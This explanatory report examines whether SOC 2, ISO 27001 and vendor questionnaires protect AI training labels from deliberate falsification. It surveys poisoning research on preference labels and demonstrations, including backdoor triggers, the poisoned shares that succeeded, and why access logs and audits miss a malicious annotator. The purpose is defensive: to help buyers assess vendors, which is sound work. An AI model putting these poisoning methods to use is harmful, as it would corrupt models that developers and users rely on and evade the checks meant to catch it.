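# Do SOC 2, ISO 27001 and vendor questionnaires protect the integrity of AI training labels?

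## How training labels are bought and how vendors are vetted

A training label is a human judgement attached to an example that an AI model learns from. It may be a category, a ranking of two answers, a score, or a whole answer written for the model to imitate. AI developers buy many labels from annotation vendors, companies that recruit and manage the people (annotators) who produce them. Silva's investigation for the research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for this work. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only intermediaries identified in public sources.

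Before signing a contract, a developer usually vets an annotation vendor like any other supplier that handles its data, by asking for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate and sending a security questionnaire. These instruments come from general information security, and buyers mostly use them to judge whether a supplier will keep data from leaking. Bought labels also carry the risk of label poisoning, in which someone deliberately falsifies labels to change how the trained model behaves. An annotator with a valid account can do this during an ordinary shift, without leaking data or breaking into a system.

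### What training does with a label

Some training labels are categories. For example, an annotator reads a forum post and marks it "threat of violence" or "no threat". A developer uses many thousands of these labeled posts to train a classifier, a model that assigns the same categories to posts nobody has read. The developer then uses the classifier to filter what a chatbot receives or produces. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes a worker who labels this kind of material to train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content.

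A demonstration is a complete answer to a prompt. Given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the annotator writes the explanation, and the developer trains the model to predict that text piece by piece, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to produce whatever the annotator wrote, true or false. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, reports that text generated by stronger models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

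A preference label affects the developer's model indirectly, through a reward model. The annotator sees one prompt with two answers, A and B, and records which is better. The developer uses a large set of these comparisons to train the reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single number, r. In the standard formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), and training adjusts the numbers so that the recorded choices become more probable. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, that probability is about 0.73. Recording "A" then causes a small adjustment in A's favour, while recording "B" causes a larger one in B's favour, because the adjustment grows as the probability of the recorded choice falls.

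The chatbot then generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot's parameters towards the answers that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.) A preference label therefore affects answers to prompts that no annotator saw. Human work has also held its value better for preference labels than for other kinds. Academic studies find that machine-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

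### One batch, from instructions to delivery

| Step | Who can affect the label | How |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Developer and vendor | They define what counts as a correct label |
| Staffing | Vendor, subcontractor | They decide who gets an account; no label exists yet |
| Annotation | Annotator | Chooses the label, and can often revise it later |
| Review | Reviewer, team manager, project lead | Approves or rejects the label; in some tools, replaces it |
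| Delivery | Whoever exports the file | Can edit or omit labels before sending them |
| Processing | Developer | Discards, averages and rounds labels before training |

The developer and the vendor first agree on written instructions. Few buyers publish theirs, but Nvidia did in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Those instructions run to several pages and cover which tasks to skip, five qualities to rate from 1 to 5, how to rank the two answers on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and a ban on copying text from chatbots. Annotators also had to justify each ranking in a sentence or two. The vendor then delivers the labels in instalments. Lambert describes a typical preference contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the early ones used for calibration and losing the largest share to quality problems.

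Nvidia bought its 40,476 comparisons through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, whose annotators numbered more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. Other buyers are further removed from their annotators. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, which hired staffing agencies when its own recruiting could not keep up, so two companies stood between Google and some of the people grading and rewriting the AI's answers. A union organiser quoted by Fraizer estimated that Google used seven to ten such contractors in all.

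The developer may never meet any of these people. *InterMT* (2025), a paper presenting a preference dataset of mixed text and images, reports that the dataset's makers had no direct contact with the annotators and that the vendor ran the entire process. In a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which data work platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers who select preferred outputs.

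Most vendors add review. For *StarFlow* (2025), a project on turning sketches into software workflows, the vendor put each annotation through at least three independent review stages. How far reviewers can change a label depends on the labelling software. In Label Studio Enterprise, according to HumanSignal's *User roles and permissions*, a reviewer can "review and update task annotations". Under Labelbox's *Roles and permissions*, ordinary annotators can modify only their own labels, while reviewers, team managers and project leads can modify other people's. Under Encord's *annotate project roles and permissions*, reviewers cannot annotate, and only administrators can export labels or switch the scheme of categories. An assessor therefore has to ask a vendor that promises "three rounds of review" whether its reviewers can change labels, because each round may add another account that can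 write a false label.

The developer also alters labels for legitimate reasons. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged the scores and rounded the result. Suppose that three people judged a comparison and two honestly put answer B slightly ahead (+1 each), while the third falsified the judgement to −1. The average is one third, which rounds to zero, a tie, and Nvidia did not train its reward model on ties. Had the honest scores been +2 and the false one −2, the gap of four would have removed the comparison. Under these rules, one annotator out of three cannot reverse the result if the other two agree, but can get the comparison excluded from training. A single vote of "neither response is valid" was an even easier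 way to exclude it.

### Two senses of integrity

Computer security rests on three properties (Schneier and Ottenheimer, *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*). Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Availability means they can reach it when they need it. Integrity is harder to define because people use the word for two different things.

Trend Micro's *What Is Data Integrity?* gives the definition used by NIST, the US standards institute, under which data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation since its creation. Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* (2025) calls that the narrow meaning and adds a broader one, under which data must be correct and accurate from the moment of collection. One reader, Clive Robinson, objected in the comments that integrity concerns only the passage of data from one point to another, so garbage that arrives unchanged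 has kept its integrity. He may be right about the word, but label buyers still face the problem he describes, because labels can be wrong when they are made and then arrive unchanged.

In this report, a label is **unaltered** if nobody has changed it without permission since the annotator submitted it, and **honest** if the annotator made a real attempt at the judgement the instructions asked for. For a buyer, label integrity requires both.

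Access restrictions, change logs and checksums (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file does) are good defences against a database administrator who flips finished labels. They don't protect against a malicious annotator who sees that answer A is better but records B through a valid account. The log shows the right person submitting one label to the right task, and the checksum matches because it was computed from the false label. To find the fault, somebody has to look at the two answers, or at the annotator's record across many tasks. The same is true when a reviewer with permission to overwrite labels does so dishonestly, because the software records an authorised change.

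An honest label can still be wrong, for example when an annotator misses an error in a piece of code and prefers the wrong answer. Schneier's broad meaning of integrity counts such inadvertent errors as failures, but label integrity as defined here does not, though the buyer will still want few of them. The honest error rate is the share of labels that are wrong or disputed without any intent to falsify. It matters in practice because falsified labels can go unnoticed among the mistakes.

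What counts as an honest attempt depends on what the developer wanted from its annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who supply independent evidence about some fact, and annotators who speak with authority for a wider population. An annotator who ignores the instructions in favour of personal taste has failed if the developer wanted an extension of its own judgement. But when the developer wants a population's views, an unusual answer may be valid, and an assessor who treated every dissenting label as suspect would throw away good data. The developer therefore has to specify the annotators' role in the instructions before anyone can call a label false.

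### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and questionnaires

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to prevent or detect failures. The accountant judges them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. An ISO 27001 certificate is a certification body's statement that a company's system for managing information security meets an international standard, within a stated scope. The company's Statement of Applicability lists the controls it has chosen or excluded. A vendor questionnaire is a list of security questions that the supplier answers about itself, often on a standard template such as the SIG or the CAIQ. Buyers ask for the report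 and the certificate because an outsider has already checked the supplier, so each customer doesn't have to. The software company GitLab also gives its contractual and regulatory duties as a reason in its published purchasing rules, *Security Third Party Risk Management*. It prefers a SOC 2 Type 2 report, accepts an ISO 27001 certificate with supporting documents, and takes a questionnaire from some lower-risk suppliers that have neither.

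### Security as secrecy

When sellers of labelling services write about security, they mostly mean confidentiality. Labelbox's *Protect your AI* (2023), a guide to choosing a labelling partner, opens with workers who posted intimate photographs taken by development versions of iRobot vacuum cleaners. It tells buyers that the most important question is how the partner will "secure my data", and calls SOC 2 and ISO 27001 part of the gold standard. It recommends measures including encryption, restricted access, clean desks and a ban on mobile phones in the workroom. In one sentence, it also advises customers to keep the ability to track modifications to their data. Scale AI's undated early announcement of a SOC 2 Type 1 report named only the criteria's Security category and presented the result as proof that customer data was safe. HumanSignal's *Manage and Restrict Access to Your Data at a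 More Granular Level* introduces project roles as protection against improper access and the cost of a data breach, though these roles also determine who can rewrite a label.

Buyers also worry about leaks. Amazon's cloud business recommends labelling vendors to its customers, and Silva found that its promotional material describes screening them for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Google reportedly left Scale AI in 2025, after Meta bought 49 per cent of the company, to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. These fears are reasonable, because a batch of prompts can reveal what a developer is building and some batches contain private material.

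GitLab lists "corruption or loss of data" among the risks its reviews address. But the depth of a review depends on the sensitivity of the data the supplier will handle, and for the two least sensitive classes the security team approves the purchase without an assessment. GitLab wrote these rules for suppliers in general. Because they focus on the data a buyer sends, they would miss much of the risk in buying labels, which comes from the data the vendor returns. For example, a vendor that ranks answers to harmless public prompts receives nothing secret, so it could be approved without an assessment even though its labels will shape the finished model.

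### An invented batch

To make the documents easier to test, suppose a developer buys 100,000 preference comparisons from a vendor with 400 annotators, who each judge 250. Each comparison gets one label, which is cheaper than Nvidia's three to five but leaves no other labels to average it with. Ten of the annotators are malicious. Each of them deliberately reverses 50 labels, recording the answer they think is worse as the better one, and labels the other 200 comparisons honestly.

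The ten make up 2.5% of the workforce, and each has falsified a fifth of their own work, for a total of 500 labels, or 0.5% of the batch. All 500 arrive in the right format from the account to which the vendor assigned the task, and nobody changes them afterwards, so a line-by-line check of the delivered file against the vendor's database would find no difference. Someone who opened one comparison at random would have a 1 in 200 chance of finding a falsified label, and would then have to tell it from an honest mistake. The count is 500 whether the ten spread their reversals over every subject in the batch or concentrate them on one.

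## Deciding what tampering the assessment must catch

Malicious annotators, like the ten in the invented batch, are one of five sources of bad labels for a developer. A control that stops one source may do nothing about another, so the assessor has to decide which sources matter before reading the vendor's documents.

### Five ways labels go wrong

| What happens | Can access control stop it in principle? | Trace |
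|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No. The right person is doing the assigned work | Disagreement with other annotators, mostly on hard tasks |
| Careless or fraudulent work for pay | In part. Identity checks can stop people sharing or selling accounts | Very fast answers, repeated patterns, mistakes on easy tasks |
| Malicious annotator | No. It can only limit how many tasks one person reaches | Wrong labels that favour one outcome, from an account that otherwise looks normal |
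| Intruder using stolen credentials | Yes | Logins from unfamiliar devices or places, edits to finished labels |
| Reviewer, manager or subcontractor who changes labels or instructions in bulk | In part. The vendor can require a second person's approval | Edit history and dated versions of the instructions, if these people cannot alter them |

An assessor has to distinguish tampering from honest error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, expertise and screen design among the causes of honest error, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds the shortage of experts. Honest errors can also favour one outcome, because people tend to prefer long answers, and fluent answers even when those answers are wrong. A pattern in an annotator's mistakes is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove malice.

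People who click through tasks for money don't care which answer is chosen, so their mistakes turn up on every subject. Hidden test items, which are tasks with known answers mixed into normal work, catch them fairly well. A malicious annotator has a reason to do good work on every subject except the one they are targeting, and will pass any hidden test item about something else. Annotators can also have motives other than sabotage. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators who understand how a developer combines their votes can gain by misreporting their preferences, because this pulls the model towards their own views.

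Access control works best against intruders, and the breach at the annotation vendor Mercor, covered later, shows that outsiders do get in. But an intruder who takes over an annotator's account and labels the assigned tasks produces the same false labels as a malicious annotator, and the two cases differ only in the login record.

Bulk changes are the hardest of the five to detect from the labels alone. Suppose a project manager rewrites the instructions so that annotators must prefer the wrong kind of answer on one subject. The annotators all follow the instructions honestly and agree with one another, so comparing their judgements reveals nothing wrong. To catch this, the developer has to compare the instructions on the annotators' screens with the ones it agreed to. A subcontractor who controls several accounts can also make false judgements agree. Nvidia's rule of keeping the three judgements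 that agree most would keep three false ones if they came from the same subcontractor.

### Early experiments on preference labels

Most poisoning experiments try to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests of the finished model miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

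In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assume the attacker is an annotator. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the choice in a small share of these comparisons. They then trained LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, as described earlier.

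The reward model was easy to corrupt. Falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 73% to 42.5%. Accuracy here means how often the model gave the higher score to the answer that people had judged safer. On ordinary prompts, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so a developer running the usual tests would have seen no problem.

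The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to falsify about 5% of the comparisons before it gave harmful answers across all subjects, which they thought might be impractical for a real attacker. When they falsified only comparisons about murder, 3% of the dataset was enough, but the effect spread little to other subjects. They suspect the method tolerates false labels because honest annotators disagree so often. Even with untampered training data, their reward model contradicted the recorded human choice in about a quarter of test comparisons, which they considered a strong result.

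How practical it is to falsify 5% of the labels depends on who the attacker is. In the hypothetical batch, each of the 400 annotators supplies 0.25% of the labels. An annotator who falsified every label they supplied could not reach even 0.5%, and reaching 5% would take 20 such annotators. A subcontractor who runs 20 accounts could reach 5% alone, and so could a reviewer with permission to overwrite labels.

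Rando and Tramèr also tested their attack under conditions that favored the attacker. The annotator wrote the prompts as well as ranking the answers, the developer reused those prompts for reinforcement learning, and nobody checked the labels. Many annotators only rank answers to prompts someone else wrote, so they cannot insert a trigger.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested that weaker position in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024). They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on the same Anthropic data, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. Without a trigger, they had to reverse a large share of the labels. Reversing a selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%, and even a random attack with a trigger worked better than a selective one without it.

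Their abstract gives a more alarming figure, that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough. This applies only to an attacker who adds a trigger and knows which comparisons will influence the model most. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, poisoning a random 0.5% produced a rating of 2.26, about the same as poisoning a random 0.1%, while poisoning the most influential 0.5% produced 3.42. To find the most influential comparisons, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the clean dataset. The comparisons that mattered for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models. An annotator is unlikely to know which comparisons matter most, though an insider at the developer might. Attackers may also need fewer labels as methods improve. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), which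 calls an annotator who can only reverse preference labels "arguably the most realistic scenario", describes a way to reach the same reward function with fewer reversals.

An attacker may want publicity rather than harmful answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make FLAN-T5 XXL, a chatbot with 11 billion parameters, mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably without a trigger. They added invented comparisons to two public datasets, equal to 1% of one and 4.6% of the other. In these comparisons, a fluent answer containing the wanted mention was usually marked as the better one. They also put the wanted answers among the demonstrations.

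The attack worked in 18 of 24 cases, meaning the mention the attacker wanted became more frequent over three rounds of training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, it appeared in answers to almost every prompt. A developer would surely notice a chatbot that praises one company in every answer, so the subtler cases are more worrying. The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons. This attacker wrote new answers as well as ranking them, so the result applies most directly to vendors who sell both services.

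Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonBench* that the effect of poisoned data varies widely between models. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mention a chosen name when a trigger appeared. Averaged over four names, the mention rate rose by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. In a second test, they reversed labels in 5% of another dataset. Helpfulness fell sharply when the trigger appeared, while honesty fell much less. A training method designed to cope with noisy labels gave little protection.

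Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their results support this only weakly at the low end. For Llama-3-8B, they fitted the curve log f = 143.37r − 7.41, where f is how often the model mentions "Tesla" and r is the poisoned share. If the logarithm is natural, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.12% with a poisoned share of 0.5%, and 4.5% with a share of 3%. Doubling the frequency of such a rare mention would hardly matter to most developers. However, this curve isn't a safe guide for other models. The curve fitted to Qwen-1.5-14B gives about 6.5% at a poisoned share of 3%, but the measured rise was 65 percentage points.

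### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most quoted recent result comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Every model trained with 250 poisoned documents produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, but none did with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

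Those documents were part of the pretraining text, the mostly web material that a model learns from before it sees any bought labels. The figure of 250 is therefore not a direct measure of how many false preference labels would corrupt a chatbot. But Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on demonstrations, which are closer to what vendors sell. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of clean examples and examples of complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the effect of a given number of poisoned ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

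If that also holds for preference labels, a large dataset would offer no protection, and a percentage is the wrong measure of the danger. Rando and Tramèr thought the percentage mattered more than the count, because two rounds of reinforcement learning on data with 3% poison did less damage than one round with 5%. But a second round repeats the same examples and doesn't show what happens when a developer adds clean data, so the question remains open for preference labels.

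Developers often buy demonstrations and preferences from different vendors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of poisoning both. They trained Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 demonstrations, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 2% of the refusals (90 examples) with harmful answers made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the attack's trigger. Training on clean preference data afterwards reduced that rate to nearly zero.

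A developer who tested only the finished model at that point would conclude that the poisoned demonstrations had done no harm. Yet when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and up to 1% of the comparisons used for DPO, the attack succeeded nearly every time. With clean demonstrations, the smallest Qwen model needed 2% poisoned comparisons for the same result. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, even 5% poisoned comparisons achieved little unless the demonstrations were poisoned too. This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, who succeeded at 5% with poisoned demonstrations but report that the attack also works without them.

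Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking demonstrations and preferences from separate sources, because in their tests a clean reward model rarely picked the attacker's answers unless most candidates contained the mention the attacker wanted. Sanderson and colleagues' result adds the condition that at least one source must be honest. Two vendors who hire through the same subcontractor may not be separate sources.

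Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor either. It removed the ones Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one type of attack grew stronger. The experiment poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters. On one test of the largest model, the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after training on demonstrations and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, and the poisoned data were again documents, not labels.

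Other recent work suggests that a model can learn false preferences without following them much in its own answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used to train two models with DPO were false. After training, the models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from less than 7%. When the models wrote their own answers to new prompts, the attack succeeded far less often.

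Some reinforcement learning now uses no preference labels, because a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) claims that 200 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor in this kind of training, whatever the size of the dataset. The attack changes only the prompts, so an assessor whose vendor supplies prompts for such training has to ask who can write or edit them, even if the vendor delivers no human judgements.

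### From simulations to real vendors

In all these experiments, researchers falsified the data themselves, mostly in public datasets and without a vendor's quality checks. The models were small compared with today's leading systems. A developer that collects several judgements per comparison, as Nvidia did, would remove some of the false labels before training. These differences mostly favour the simulated attacker, but a real attacker could be a subcontractor with hundreds of accounts, or could choose prompts with the current model in mind, which Rando and Tramèr could not do with their old dataset.

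None of the experiments is a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning through a commercial annotation vendor. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of attacks through the public web. The Mercor breach alone doesn't establish such a case, because stealing data is different from falsifying labels. A lack of public cases would not be very reassuring, since a developer that never looks for falsified labels will have none to report. An assessor can accurately tell a developer that label poisoning works in experiments and that its frequency in practice is unknown.

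### Setting the target

For preference labels, it is reasonable to aim to catch tampering with as little as 0.5% of the data. That is the smallest share at which Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model, using comparisons chosen at random. Attacks on finished chatbots needed 2% to 5% when they used false comparisons without special knowledge or help from a second source. Aiming for 0.5% therefore leaves some margin in case an attacker is better informed or another vendor supplies poisoned demonstrations. A developer can argue for a higher share if its annotators write neither prompts nor answers, because Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse far more labels when they did not add a trigger.

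The target also has to cover falsified labels concentrated in one subject. If all 500 falsified labels in the invented batch fall in a subject with 2,000 comparisons, a quarter of that subject's labels are false, but a random sample of the whole batch will still contain, on average, only 1 false label in 200. The developer should therefore name the subjects where false labels would do the most damage, such as refusals or medical advice, and have each tested separately.

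The limit for falsified demonstrations should be a count rather than a percentage, because the 90 harmful answers in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment were only 0.4% of the demonstrations, and Souly and colleagues found that adding clean examples gave little protection. About 100 falsified answers on one subject is a sensible limit, even though clean preference training might later undo the damage. None of these experiments covers category labels for a content filter, so the 0.5% figure is only a starting point for those labels.

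The developer can then write the target into the assessment in these terms, adding the probability of detection it wants:

- **Preference labels:** before training, detect falsified labels that make up 0.5% of a batch, including when they are confined to one subject, and whether they come from several annotators or from one person with bulk access.
- **Demonstrations:** before training, detect 100 falsified answers on one subject, whatever the size of the batch.

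## Reading a SOC 2 report for label integrity

Once an assessor has written down a target for tampering, they can search the vendor's SOC 2 report for controls that would meet it. Companies normally share these reports only with customers, prospective customers and others with a business reason to read them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has published one of its own. METR doesn't sell labels, but its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) has the same parts that an annotation vendor's report would have.

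### How the report fits together

The report opens with a three-page opinion from METR's auditor, the accounting firm Insight Assurance. The auditor concludes that METR's description of its system follows the AICPA's rules for such descriptions, and that the controls described there were suitably designed on 1 August 2025. In the one-page assertion that follows, METR's management makes the same claims. METR also wrote the next part, the system description, which covers its software, staff of about 30, data, procedures and security promises. The last part lists METR's controls under each criterion.

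For a SOC 2 report, the vendor describes its promises and practices, and the auditor judges whether the description is fair and the controls suit the promises. The auditor does not inspect the product. METR's platform runs tests on AI models and scores the results, but its 40-page report doesn't show whether any score was right. Similarly, an annotation vendor's report can be entirely accurate even if some of the vendor's labels are wrong.

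The opinion also offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, and it holds only if METR's controls worked and its hosting company ran the controls expected of it. A paragraph on inherent limitations lists human error and "the circumvention of controls". This wording is standard and doesn't indicate a weakness at METR. But it doesn't quite describe a malicious annotator, who can record a false label through their own account without circumventing any control.

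METR's report is a type 1, so it covers the design of the controls on a single date, August 1, 2025. The auditor signed it four and a half months later, and METR notes that it had changed its main evaluation software in the meantime. An annotation vendor's workforce and subcontractors could change just as much in that time, so an assessor should ask what has changed since the date or period the report covers.

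### Tests and exceptions

A type 2 report adds the auditor's tests of each control and their results. Suppose an annotation vendor lists the control "we perform background checks on new annotators". The auditor gets a list of everyone who joined during the period, picks perhaps 25 names and asks to see their checks. If two are missing, the auditor records an exception in the report, often with an explanation from management. The auditor may still give a favourable opinion after deciding that the failure was minor or that another control made up for it. An assessor who reads only the opinion would miss the exception.

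Some exceptions matter much more for labels than others. For example, letting former reviewers keep permission to edit finished labels for a month after they leave matters more than completing a security training course late, because someone could have used the former reviewers' accounts to change many labels.

A clean test result for background checks also shows only that the vendor ran them, not what the annotators did afterwards. If all 400 annotators in the invented batch joined during the audit period, a random sample of 25 has about a 48% chance of including at least one of the ten malicious ones. The auditor would open that person's file, find the background check and correctly mark the control as working.

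The same applies to controls that check labels. If the vendor promises to suspend anyone who scores below 85% on hidden test items, an auditor can compare the scores with the suspensions to confirm that the vendor followed its rule, but this doesn't show that the rule catches malicious annotators.

### What the vendor can leave out

Zeltser, a security writer, notes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the company being examined chooses both the auditor and the systems the report covers. METR, for example, left out its developers' test environments. An annotation vendor could reasonably do the same, but it could also get a report on the labelling software it rents to customers and leave out the separate service in which its own workforce produces labels. The report would carry the company's name and might look sufficient to a buyer of that service. An assessor should therefore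 check that the report's system description covers the annotators' tool, the people who label and review, and the process that exports the finished file.

The vendor can also carve out a subcontractor, which leaves that company's own controls outside the examination. METR carved out Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its platform. Under METR's report, AWS is responsible for guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware. The auditor did not examine AWS, but METR reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report each year.

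Carving out a staffing agency matters a great deal for labels, unlike carving out a hosting company, which usually matters little, because the agency may recruit, check and supervise the annotators. If a main contractor hires through agencies, as GlobalLogic did for Google, its SOC 2 report could carve out the agencies and so leave out the people who produce the labels. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the relevant controls at the subcontractor.

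A carve-out list can leave out some of a company's suppliers. METR also uses Auth0 to manage logins, Checkr for background checks and GitHub for source code, but it treats only AWS as a "subservice organization", the AICPA's term for a subcontractor whose controls the company needs in order to keep its promises. A vendor that believes its own controls are enough might leave its staffing agencies off the list. The assessor should ask the vendor to name every company whose workers can create or change a label, and compare the answer with the report.

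A SOC 2 report may leave some controls to the buyer. It lists these as "complementary user entity controls", which the customer must carry out for the vendor's controls to achieve their purpose. METR needs none, which makes sense for a platform that only METR operates. An annotation vendor might require customers to remove their own former employees from the labelling tool, or to check delivered labels for accuracy. If it requires the accuracy check, a buyer who treats the SOC 2 report as a substitute for that check has misread the report.

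### Promises as the measure

The auditor judges the controls against AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* counts 61 criteria in the later 2022 text. A report on Security alone uses only the common criteria, CC1.1 to CC9.2, which apply to all five categories. Processing integrity adds five more, PI1.1 to PI1.5. METR chose Security alone, so its auditor did not assess those five.

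Many criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are mainly the commitments the vendor has made to its customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements. The same criterion can therefore require different things from two vendors, depending on what they have promised.

METR's commitments cover restricted access, intrusion detection, vulnerability scans, incident handling, encryption, and data retention and disposal, but not the correctness of results. If an annotation vendor made only these commitments, an auditor would have little basis for faulting it over false labels.

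A SOC 2 report may not cover a promise the vendor made in one buyer's contract. The AICPA text distinguishes commitments to all customers from those that meet an individual customer's needs, and METR's auditor notes that a system description serves the common needs of many readers. A buyer who has negotiated a clause on label integrity should check whether the vendor's description mentions it, because otherwise the auditor may not have considered it.

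Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", characteristics to consider when judging whether a company meets it. The AICPA does not require an auditor to assess whether the company addresses each one, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, an accounting firm's guide to the updated text, repeats that controls need not cover them all. Some points of focus sound as though they were written for label poisoning. An assessor can base questions on them, but can't assume that the vendor does what they describe.

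The number of controls in a report is also a poor guide to how much protection a vendor has. METR's annual risk assessment appears under six criteria, and its background checks under two. Repeating a control is normal, because one procedure can help meet several criteria, but it means the list has more entries than there are separate controls.

### The malicious annotator under the Security criteria

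Five groups of common criteria seem most likely to stop the ten annotators in the invented batch.

**Background checks (CC1.4).** This criterion concerns hiring and keeping competent people, and one of its points of focus covers the background of contractors and vendors' employees as well as a company's own staff. METR lists background checks for new employees and a confidentiality agreement for contractors. That may suit a small research organisation, but at an annotation vendor, contractors could produce nearly all the labels. An auditor would inspect a sample of personnel files, which might reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but not an honest applicant who later takes a bribe to reverse 50 labels.

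**Fraud risk (CC3.3).** The company must consider the potential for fraud when it assesses risks to its objectives. METR's control is a risk assessment, done at least once a year, that includes fraud. An auditor would check the date and contents of the latest assessment. The points of focus mention fraudulent reporting, loss of assets, corruption and "other inappropriate acts", which is broad enough to include falsified labels. But an annotation vendor could satisfy an auditor by considering only workers who share accounts or bill for hours they didn't work.

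An assessor should ask to see the vendor's entry for deliberately falsified labels. If there is one, it should list the controls the vendor relies on, and the assessor can look up the tests of those controls in the report. If there isn't one, the vendor probably didn't design any of its controls with the ten annotators in mind.

The eight **access criteria (CC6)** cover logins, permissions, physical access, encryption and malicious software. METR's controls include individual accounts, role-based permissions, quarterly access reviews and removal of a departing employee's access within three days. To test controls like these, an auditor would compare the list of accounts with the list of current staff, and each person's permissions with their job. The ten annotators would pass both checks, because they are current staff and their job is to record labels.

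Access controls do more against intruders and people who have left the company. Under CC6.3, companies also have to consider "segregation of duties", which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. For labels, the assessor should look for a control that stops any one person from both overwriting finished labels and exporting the file. The vendor could meet CC6.3 by dividing other duties, such as writing and releasing software, so the assessor has to find out which duties it divided.

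**Monitoring (CC7).** CC7.2 comes closest to addressing label integrity. It requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies that could indicate malicious acts, and a point of focus in the 2020 text includes "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", which describes a malicious annotator well.

METR's controls under CC7.2 are intrusion detection, log management, infrastructure alerts, written policies, software updates and vulnerability scans. Its logs record network addresses, usernames and times. To test controls like these, an auditor would inspect the monitoring tools' settings and follow some alerts to see whether staff responded. An annotator who logs in from the usual computer at the usual time and chooses the wrong answer would not trigger an alert.

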